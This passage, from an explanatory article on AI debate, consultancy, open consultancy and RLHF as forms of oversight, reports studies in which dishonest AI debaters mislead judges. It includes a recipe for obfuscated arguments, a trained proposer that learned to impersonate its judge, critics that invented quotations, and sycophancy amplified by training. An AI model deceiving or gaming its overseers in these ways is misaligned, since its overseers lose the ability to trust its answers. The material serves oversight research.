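| Judge overlooked or misread something | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | – | 26% |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | – |

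A debate could get more than one label. Counting some rarer causes, the human debates averaged 2.4 labels each and the GPT-4 Turbo debates 1.8. The samples are also small. The 46% is 11 of 24 debates, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 65%, so its difference from the 67% could be due to chance.

In both experiments, the dishonest debater most often won because the honest debater used evidence poorly. In the GPT-4 Turbo debates, the story often contained a line that plainly proved the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said, and the honest debater never quoted it. If better honest debaters had won every debate lost through poor use of evidence, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91% with human debaters and from 88% to about 96% with GPT-4 Turbo. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of these debates also went wrong in other ways and a more skilful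 dishonest debater would make a stronger case too. The labels may also exaggerate the problem, because here too the people assigning them knew the answer.

Debaters should fail to answer their opponents less often as they become more skilful. Judges can read more carefully, and a rule could make them wait for a second round. But if the story contains no decisive line, even a more skilful debater has none to quote. Michael and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with knowledge that comes from long experience, such as an expert's trained intuition. The expert may know the answer without having a reason short enough to give in a debate.

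Even a debater who knows the truth and has an argument for it may struggle to convince the judge. In their 2026 experiments on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy to learn from.

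Judges' mistaken intuitions could become a bigger problem as debaters improve. They contributed to 29% of the failures with human debaters, who could appeal to what the judge already believed, but only 5% with GPT-4 Turbo. The two teams defined this category a little differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Carro and colleagues found something similar when they instructed model judges to hold a mistaken general belief about a scientific topic. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right answer 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Being told to believe something isn't the same as believing it, but the results show that debate can leave a prejudiced judge about as wrong as before.

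### Quotations without arguments

One way to limit a dishonest debater is to let the debaters use only quotations from the story, so that neither can add an argument that gives a genuine quotation a false meaning. This restriction made the GPT-4 Turbo judge more accurate in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

People may already discount the arguments somewhat. Of the 16 human judges who answered a feedback survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. A ban on arguments would also make some failures worse. If the right answer depends on an inference from several scattered hints, an honest debater needs to explain how they fit together. On a mathematics problem that the judge can already see, there's nothing to quote, so a debater can help only by explaining.

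### Asking several judges

Careless mistakes by individual judges are easier to deal with, because several judges can vote. Khan and colleagues had four to eight human judgements of each question in each format, so they could calculate how often a group vote would have been right. When they weighted votes by the judges' confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and was highest with six votes. There were only 47 questions, so 98% is one wrong answer. Voting also made consultancy more accurate, but still less accurate than debate.

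A majority vote of six judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 98.6% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated and ties were settled at random. The actual result was close to that figure, which suggests that few questions fooled most of the judges. The researchers leave open whether voting cancelled out mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters.

Carro and colleagues also found that voting helped human judges. After debates about obscure science, groups whose votes were weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% beforehand (*p* = 0.028). Most of that gain came from the debates, since individual judges were right about 60% of the time after reading them. No voting method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges.

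Models probably gain less because they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models at judging whether answers were correct, gives a formula for this. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and *c* is the average correlation between their errors, then

variance of the panel's error = *e*(1 − *e*)(1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)/*K*.

Using ten judges cuts the variance to a tenth if their errors are unrelated (*c* = 0), but extra judges change nothing if their errors are identical (*c* = 1). The best three-judge panel in the experiment was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

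A majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely if most judges lean the wrong way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates about stories included a debater whose argument exploited a cognitive bias. People sided with that debater in 121 of 196 judgements, or 62%. One was persuaded by the argument that a colonel's baggy suit had large pockets. The 13 judges whose explanations alluded to the bias chose the biased side about as often as the rest, though those who pointed out some other flaw in the reasoning chose it less often (9 of 19). If five judges voted independently, each with a 62% chance of choosing the biased side, a majority would choose it 72% of the time.

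### Errors that neither debater can find

In the archive debate, B could always tell which half of A's total was false, because B could add up the numbers. The method fails if B knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate between people, mostly on physics puzzles with counterintuitive answers. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that dishonest debaters can often deliberately create what they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be an error, but neither knows where.

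Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime, meaning that its only divisors are 1 and itself. A says it is and makes three claims: no number from 2 to 31 divides it, none from 32 to 61 does, and none from 62 to 92 does. A doesn't need to check larger numbers, because if 8,633 were the product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them would be below 93.

B can quickly show that A is wrong. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 isn't prime, but the test doesn't show which of A's three claims is false. With a number this small, B can try every candidate and find the factor 89. No published method would find a factor of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, in a practical amount of time. B would have to pick a range blindly, A would split it into smaller ranges, and B would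 almost certainly end up attacking a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 only as an illustration. In a real debate, they think, B could probably convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than finding a factor. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and those had no such giveaway. Their recipe is roughly:

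1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong.
2. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say and would support your answer if true.
3. Defend the subclaim in the same way.

If a liar's subclaim had an independent 50% chance of being true at each level, the liar would reach a true one within five levels 97% of the time. An honest debater who attacks that subclaim will lose. If all the subclaims are false, the liar has several useful falsehoods to build on.

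The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are correct or that exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks 100 random steps and finds no error, the chance that the argument is sound rises only to 53%. Reaching 91% would take 900 checks. A dishonest critic can exploit the same doubt by insisting that a sound argument has an error somewhere.

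Some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for their physics questions had about 30 steps before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. Even with 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. They conclude that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find an error, or if it can still hold with a few errors in it.

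They suggest that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier who can use random numbers. This is well short of PSPACE, the result for debaters with unlimited computing power.

Michael and colleagues didn't see obfuscated arguments cause much trouble in their debates. That is reassuring for debates about stories, where a single quotation can often settle the question, but it is little evidence about problems that need long chains of reasoning. Even in free-form debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano were less sure that liars needed obfuscated arguments, because liars could also be ambiguous or change the subject.

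### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which B doesn't have to find the error. A, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. A then picks a subclaim and bets that B's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

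Suppose A falsely says that a huge number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but neither debater knows which. B gives each "no factor here" claim a 90% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false, so these estimates fit B's view that the number isn't prime. If A bets that 90% is too low for some range, A gains 0.1 if the range has no factor and loses 0.9 if it does. On average A gains

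0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A can profit only by knowing better than B where the factor is, and the protocol assumes that the two have similar abilities.

If the number is prime and B makes the same estimates, every "no factor here" claim is true. An honest A can therefore bet on any of these claims and gain 0.1 for certain, whereas an obfuscated lie gains A nothing on average.

The profit shrinks if B spreads the doubt more thinly at each level. After two levels of ten subclaims, B has to be wrong about each by only one percentage point. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes every round, but this works well only for what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments. An argument has stability constant *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*.

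In the prime-number argument, a 10% doubt about each of ten subclaims can overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 10. The claim that most studies find a drug effective is less sensitive to such doubts. If two-thirds of the studies support it, *ρ* is about 4, however many studies there are. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. Six levels require about 4,000 debates when *ρ* is 4 and a million when *ρ* is 10. The larger number is no better than if B chose which of ten subclaims to challenge at random at each level.

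The protocol limits what a liar can gain from obfuscation, but its guarantee for a truthful prover holds only if the prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. If the only available argument depends on every step, as most mathematical proofs do, the protocol may reject it even though it's true, because it can't distinguish it from a false argument that is equally fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because an honest estimator can still avoid losing to a false argument. They suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

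The estimator's side of the guarantee is also far from practical. The bound on B's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The theory also assumes that the final human judgements are correct. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and fixed for the July 2026 version.

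### Were the liars good enough?

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate how well debate works, because their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or never discovered a stronger way to defend false answers. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because a reader would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Error analysis can't settle it either, because it covers only the debates that dishonest debaters won. It can reveal chances the honest debaters missed, but not how dishonest debaters could have won the debates they lost.

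By the Elo formula, 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 346 points for the honest side. The gap between the best-of-16 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo was 201 points. If better training made dishonest debaters that much more persuasive and honest debaters didn't improve, accuracy would fall to about 70%.

Besides their tendency to concede when defending a wrong answer, there are other good reasons to think models have been weak liars. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied lone persuaders and found that models were equally persuasive with true and false claims when their listeners weren't confident. True claims had an advantage only when people were already confident of the truth. In the one experiment that compared human and model persuaders, the advantage was significant only for the humans. The study also notes that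 a model arguing for the truth is usually arguing for what it would have said anyway, so even a real advantage might come from the model's reluctance to lie.

The objection is weaker against the human debates. The same people who deceived judges in 40% of their dishonest consultancies also took part in debates, and judges were wrong in only 16% of those. They knew how to mislead judges, but an opponent usually stopped them. Honest debaters also had plenty of room to improve. In the experiments with selected arguments, the correct side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive.

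Some experiments handicap the honest side instead. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model gives a neutral explanation of the right answer and may not use persuasive techniques, while the other argues emotionally for a falsehood and may not express doubt. If the judge is fooled, this shows that confidence can beat a dry explanation, but not that it can beat an opponent who is free to attack the falsehood.

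Training is a better test because it lets debaters learn what works. Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, then rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first it argued badly for the wrong answers and sometimes gave itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training, it was ignoring the instruction and solving problems about as accurately as a proposer never given that instruction. This happened with and without a critic, though without one the proposer later learned to fool the judge. Apparently, it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

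With the weakened judge, the critics learned to invent quotations and accuse the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them. The proposer's accuracy still improved for a time. Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which proposers became more accurate while critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

These results suggest that training can favour correct answers even when some of the arguments are dishonest. They don't show what would happen if a skilled liar had to defend a false answer, because the proposer was always free to switch to the right one. Kenton and colleagues call their instruction to mislead a mild test, and leave the study of models that have learned to deceive to later work. Michael and colleagues advise against training debaters only from models that have learned to be helpful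 and honest. If debaters were trained that way, effective lies might first appear in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had practised answering them.

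## When the advocate chooses its own answer

Most of the experiments so far assigned each advocate an answer, whereas an AI system in ordinary use picks its own.

Critics object that assigning the advocate's answer by coin toss makes consultancy too easy to beat, because on half the questions the judge hears only the false case, while a debate always includes the true one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, accept that debate's lead over this kind of consultancy is worth knowing, but think it does little to help researchers find the best way to supervise a model. For that, researchers need to compare debate with a stronger alternative, such as a lone advocate with a reason to choose the true answer.

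### Open consultancy

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a rival of this kind. Suppose developers have a model that knows more than they do and may be trying to mislead them. They train it by repeating three steps:

1. The model picks one of two answers.
2. The model writes a justification for it.
3. The judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. That probability is the model's reward.

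After training, the developers no longer need the judge. They give the model a new question and accept whichever answer it picks.

The model may aim to deceive the judge, but its reward is highest when it is most convincing. For a given question, let *c* be how convincing the model can make the correct answer, and *i* how convincing it can make the incorrect one. If the model can accurately predict both, it will choose the correct answer whenever *c* is greater than *i*.

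Ordinary consultancy beats chance only under the same condition. If a coin toss assigns the consultant's side and the judge accepts a case with a probability equal to its convincingness, accuracy is ½ + ½(*c* − *i*). With *c* at 0.6 and *i* at 0.5, accuracy is 55%. An open consultant would pick the truth every time, so a small advantage for the truth is enough for perfect accuracy.

A small advantage for the false answer does as much damage as a large one. Suppose the false case is slightly more convincing on six of ten questions, at 0.55 against 0.50, and the true case wins easily on the other four, at 0.90 against 0.30. Ordinary consultancy would be right about 60% of the time and open consultancy only 40%, because the open consultant picks the more convincing case regardless of the margin.

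Roger also acknowledges that if the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming model loses no persuasiveness by picking the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Roger replies that someone who knew the judge couldn't tell the cases apart should toss a coin instead of consulting a model. That only works if developers can recognize these questions.

The judge must also ignore the fact that the model chose its answer. A judge who learned that the model nearly always chooses correctly could give every answer a near-perfect score, and the model would then have no reason to prefer right answers. Roger suggests training the judge on arguments for randomly chosen sides, so the coin toss is still used, but earlier, to train the judge.

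### A noisy judge

Roger also argued that open consultancy could beat debate when the judge is erratic. In the first of three toy models, true cases are slightly more convincing on average, but each judgement includes a large random error that the advocate can't predict. Suppose the average gap is 0.1 and each error has a standard deviation of 1. A judge comparing the two cases in a debate will prefer the true one with probability

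Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 53%,

by the earlier formula for comparing two noisy cases. An open consultant can't foresee the error either, so its best policy is to defend the side with the higher average. That is always the true side, so it is right 100% of the time.

The open consultant does better because of its training. The debate verdict depends on one noisy judgement of each case, while a model in training can learn from thousands of judgements. With these numbers, each side would need about 770 judgements for the true side to have the higher average 97.5% of the time. Few questions come up that often, so the model would have to use similar questions to learn that true cases tend to do better.

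But a model that can learn this can also learn the judge's predictable mistakes. If judges overrate false answers that sound technical, training will teach the model to choose those answers. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model, where all the judge's errors are unpredictable by assumption.

Roger thought judge noise was the main reason for consultancy's poor results. Khan and colleagues found that voting over repeated judgements didn't improve GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in consultancy, which casts some doubt on this explanation. This is only partial evidence, because a judge can misread a transcript the same way every time without the advocate being able to predict the error.

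In the second toy model, the judge reads only Spanish, most of the text is in another language, and the advocate doesn't know this. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, and anything else leaves the judge at 50% confidence. If 2% of the decisive quotations were in Spanish, debate would reach the right answer 51% of the time. An open consultant would always defend the truth, because the judge might be able to read the quotation.

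The third toy model concerns problems that take a long calculation. A debater who has to defend a particular answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result will favour the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

Debate can also protect against noise, as open consultancy does. Roger also describes "distilled debate", in which a model learns to predict who would win a debate and developers use its prediction as the answer. This averages out the judge's random errors and still lets an opponent's criticisms affect the answer.

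Roger gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% chance that it would do so on graduate-level science questions with the model reasoning before it chose an answer.

### What the coin toss is for

Julian Michael, whose team had introduced consultancy, replied to Roger's post that the 50/50 version was meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each form of supervision, not to be a practical way to get answers. Starting from 50% makes any information the judge gains easier to detect and lets researchers directly compare accuracy in consultancy and debate.

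Michael also argued that debate should have an open version. Rewarding the model for winning debates would train it to choose its answer as well as defend it. The model would then argue against whichever answer was next most likely to win. It could also reason before choosing, as in Roger's third toy model. The fair test would compare open consultancy with this form of debate.

Roger agreed that debate could gain the same benefits as a training reward, and accepted the 50/50 version as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But Roger still thought researchers asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative. This largely settles the dispute about baselines, since the two versions of consultancy serve different purposes.

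Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 experiments on persuasiveness, raised the more basic objection that *c* and *i* depend on the judge and the arrangement as well as on the arguments, though Roger had treated them as properties of the arguments. Khan could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. The truth may therefore be more convincing than the false case in a debate even if it isn't when each is argued alone. If the false case is more convincing alone, a scheming model will use it at every opportunity.

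Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable models, particularly where reasoning before choosing doesn't help much. Roger said it is an empirical question when this starts to matter.

The evidence suggests that truth's advantage varies a good deal. Judges believed the honest human consultants of 2023 far more often than the dishonest ones, but the gap was much smaller when GPT-4 Turbo judged best-of-16 consultants (roughly 94% against 86%). Roger thinks log odds are a better scale for rewards, and on that scale the second gap is still considerable, since the odds are about 16 to 1 against 6 to 1. But Carro and colleagues detected no advantage for the truth when Claude Opus 4.5 argued before people about obscure science. These results are averages, whereas open consultancy requires the truth to be more convincing on each question.

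Training can remove the advantage too. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the lone proposer chose its own answers, much like an open consultant. It learned to impersonate the judge, and could then win approval without solving the problem.

### Letting Gemini's own answer decide

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison of open consultancy and open debate in 2024, without any training or new arguments. They had already run every question with the consultant arguing each side, so for open consultancy they kept only the run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labeled the debater defending that answer the "protagonist" and recorded how often the judge sided with it. The label couldn't change the judge's verdict, so the debates were as accurate as before.

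Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions about images. On every type of task, judges agreed with Gemini at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. Kenton and colleagues report that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by Gemini when it was right and when it was wrong, but that judges were much better at noticing its mistakes when an opponent was present.

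The opponent also had a cost, because judges rejected Gemini's correct answers somewhat more often in debate. If *r* is the share of answers the advocate gets right, *x* the accuracy lost on those answers and *y* the accuracy gained on the rest, debate is better overall only when

*y*/*x* > *r*/(1 − *r*).

When the advocate is right 88% of the time, the gain on wrong answers must be more than seven times the loss on right ones. At 71%, two and a half times is enough. This helps explain why open consultancy was more accurate on the hidden-text tasks even though judges missed more of Gemini's mistakes. On the other tasks, the two formats were about equal with the strongest judge, and open consultancy did better with weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues corrected these results in July 2024, which raised open consultancy's reported accuracy.

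Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure if the aim is training. Training gives a model no incentive to correct its mistakes, even rare ones, if wrong answers earn as much approval as right ones. Open debate looks better than open consultancy at rewarding right answers over wrong ones.

The experiment doesn't test Roger's proposal, though. Gemini gave the answer it believed was right, while Roger's consultant would learn to give whichever answer it could make most convincing. Kenton and colleagues also scored the judge's verdict, whereas Roger would use the judge only during training. Commenting on the results, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and was unsurprised that it did badly when the model was mistaken. Roger most wanted to see someone train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and check whether it ended up defending answers it believed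 were wrong.

### The pull of a good record

A reliable advocate gives the judge a good reason to stop checking. Suppose judges go on believing 88% of right answers (*h*) and 40% of wrong ones (*d*), as they did with human consultants, while the advocate becomes right more often. The probability that an accepted answer is correct becomes

*rh*/(*rh* + (1 − *r*)*d*).

When *r* is 90%, this is 0.792/0.832, or about 95%.

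| How often the advocate is right | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that were correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 17% | 74% |
| 75% | 87% | 38% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 64% | 85% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 88% |

With an advocate who is right 90% of the time, the judge is right only 85% of the time, and would do better to agree with everything. Almost two-thirds of the answers the judge rejects are correct. In general, judging beats automatic agreement only if

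*r*/(1 − *r*) < (1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*).

With these rates, a judge would do better to defer to any advocate who is right more than 83% of the time. Adding an opponent wouldn't raise that threshold by much. If judges of human debates are right 84% of the time whichever side the advocate takes, they would also do better to defer to any advocate who is right more often than that.

A careful judge could still gain a little by overruling the advocate only when the evidence against its answer is very strong. But most checks would not change the judge's decision, so a judge with limited time would probably check less often. As the judge accepts more answers, right or wrong, *h* and *d* both approach 100%, and the advocate can get any wrong answer accepted. Michael suggested concentrating supervision on cases where a model is likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds that its answer is right back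 towards 50/50.

### People who knew the model was usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested how people judge a model they know to be mostly reliable. In the first of two experiments, they gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question GPT-3.5 freely, and its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a form of one-round debate.

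People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's own 75%. They reached the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model's direct answer was right, and in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong (38%). At those rates, people do better by using their own judgment than by always accepting the model's answer only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time. This model was right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better to always accept its answer.

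The judge also contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses, combined what they learned from different questions, or did both.

Reading both arguments made people rely less on the model. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for people who hadn't read them, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved over the conversation. Those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had found the same benefit with model judges, but Recchia and colleagues didn't find the matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

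In the second experiment, people had more time and could check the answer. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on much the same subjects. The participants gave an initial judgement and read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to help them check its answer.

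GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants who had the list were right 73% of the time and the rest 74%, so with or without the list, they were no more accurate after their research than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Judges in consultancy have the same difficulty with missing evidence.

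The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the questions themselves were misleading. GPT-4 had got these questions wrong, and an unbiased person searching for 20 minutes might have made the same mistakes. A separate group of ten people, who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, were right 73% of the time. This result doesn't settle the matter, because the group was too small and wasn't randomly chosen.

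The researchers also reexamined the 2022 experiment in which people who could question an assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, people who ended up right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the subject and otherwise trusted the assistant, a strategy that will stop working once models know everything their users know. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the difference doesn't show that the questioning was useless. The pattern didn't appear on the timed story questions, where people had little prior knowledge to use.

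Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. The evidence from model judges is more favourable. Elasky and colleagues had the consultant defend its own solution, and a critic helped in most of the pairings they tested.

### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

A judge who accepts everything a reliable advocate says will be accurate but gives the advocate no reason to stay honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this arrangement OpenTrust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score above 90% on them without any oversight.

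They propose measuring how much better an advocate does by arguing for the truth. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the advocate's answer when the advocate defends the right one, and *q* the probability when it defends the wrong one. Their agent score difference is

ln *p* − ln *q*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both are 1, so the difference is zero. In a debate between equal advocates who write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever advocate is being scored, so *q* is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.2 and the difference is about 1.39.

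Because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero, their experiments used a version based on squared errors. The formula in the paper simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*). With a coin toss, the average probability that a judge gives to the right answer is ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*), so

score = 4 × (average probability on the right answer) − 2.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticize using judge accuracy under random assignment, but this version of their measure gives the same information as the judge's average probability under random assignment. It supports Michael's point that researchers need to see how the judge responds to both sides to know what the supervision contributes.

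The experiment tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The advocates were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek v3, and the Claude models sometimes had a calculator. The last column converts each score with the formula above.

| Arrangement | Score | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judging | 1.24 | 81% |
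| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate did slightly better than no help, and consultancy did far worse. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the questions, which they think gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. But the consultant's only stated goal was to convince the judge, while the advocate who took no questions had the debaters' instructions, which mentioned an opponent, so either the questions or the instructions could explain the gap.

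To estimate how often a model would choose the truth if it were free to choose, they use

probability of choosing the truth = 1/(1 + e^(−score/*β*)),

where a smaller *β* means that the model responds more sharply to differences in reward. With *β* at 1, the average scores in the table imply that a model would choose the truth about 58% of the time in consultancy and 80% in debate. As *β* approaches zero, any positive score is enough to make the model choose the truth every time, which is what Roger's argument assumes. The experiment used prompted models whose answers the researchers had assigned, so it can't show how sharply a model would respond after training.

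## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a lone advocate

Developers already train assistants much as Roger proposed, by letting a model choose its answer and rewarding it when the judge approves. In RLHF, the judge is a person who rates responses, or a model that imitates human raters. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of this method, while Roger describes *Open consultancy* as almost the same as RLHF. If either comparison holds, the experiments with lone advocates are evidence about how ordinary assistants will behave as they get better at arguing.

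### How the training loop works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses.
2. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices, so that it can score any response.
4. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

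The reward model is there because people are too slow and expensive to rate every response in the last step. Its scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

probability that a rater prefers response 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))).

If raters prefer the first response 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last step, developers also penalize the model for changing too much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result about the trade-off between reward and this penalty. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*βR*), where *R* is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger *β* gives reward more weight relative to the penalty.

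Suppose a user states a false belief. The original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing responses have one reward and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*β*. The model agrees 39% of the time with *β* at 1, 76% with *β* at 5, and 96% with *β* at 10. If raters had instead preferred correction 60% of the time, a *β* of 5 would have cut agreement to 5%. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, whether the preference is for agreement or correction.

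A few excellent corrections can outweigh many small preferences for agreement, because the average log odds determine which gets the higher average reward. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that agreement beats it only 2% of the time. The nine add about 3.6 to the total log odds and the tenth subtracts about 3.9, so corrections get the higher average reward.

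### Matching RLHF to consultancy

| Consultancy | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Consultant | Model in training |
| Judge | Rater, then the reward model |
| Consultant's case | Response |
| Judge's confidence in the consultant's answer | Reward |
| Coin toss that picks the answer | None, as the model picks its own |
| Feedback that teaches the judge the right answer | Usually none |

As before, let *r* be the share of answers the model gets right, and *h* and *d* the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

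approval = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

A model can gain approval by being right more often or by making its answers more convincing. If the rates at which judges accept right answers (*h*) and wrong answers (*d*) stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds *h* − *d* points of approval. At the rates for human consultants in 2023 (88% and 40%), ten more points of accuracy would add 4.8 points of approval. At the rates for GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-16 consultants (roughly 94% and 86%), they would add 0.8. A model that is right half the time could gain five points by persuading judges to accept ten more of every hundred wrong answers.

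If the comparison holds, approval should rise faster than accuracy when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. There should be no such gap where a complete automatic check sets the reward, because *h* is then 100% and *d* is zero, so the model can raise its reward only by being right.

### Where the comparison is loose

A consultant may be assigned a false answer, but an RLHF model is not. Michael and colleagues note this difference, and also that a dishonest consultant is openly adversarial. A consultant with a false answer has to mislead the judge to win, while a model in RLHF must first happen to produce a misleading response that scores well. If the model in the example had initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, a *β* of 5 would have raised that to 7%. A low initial rate therefore offers some protection, but less under stronger optimization.

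Raters also usually compare two responses, but neither response answers the other as it would in a debate, and both may reach the same conclusion. If a model is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent, only 42% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. Both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, and in those pairs the rater can reward only differences in explanation or style. Real attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is probably smaller.

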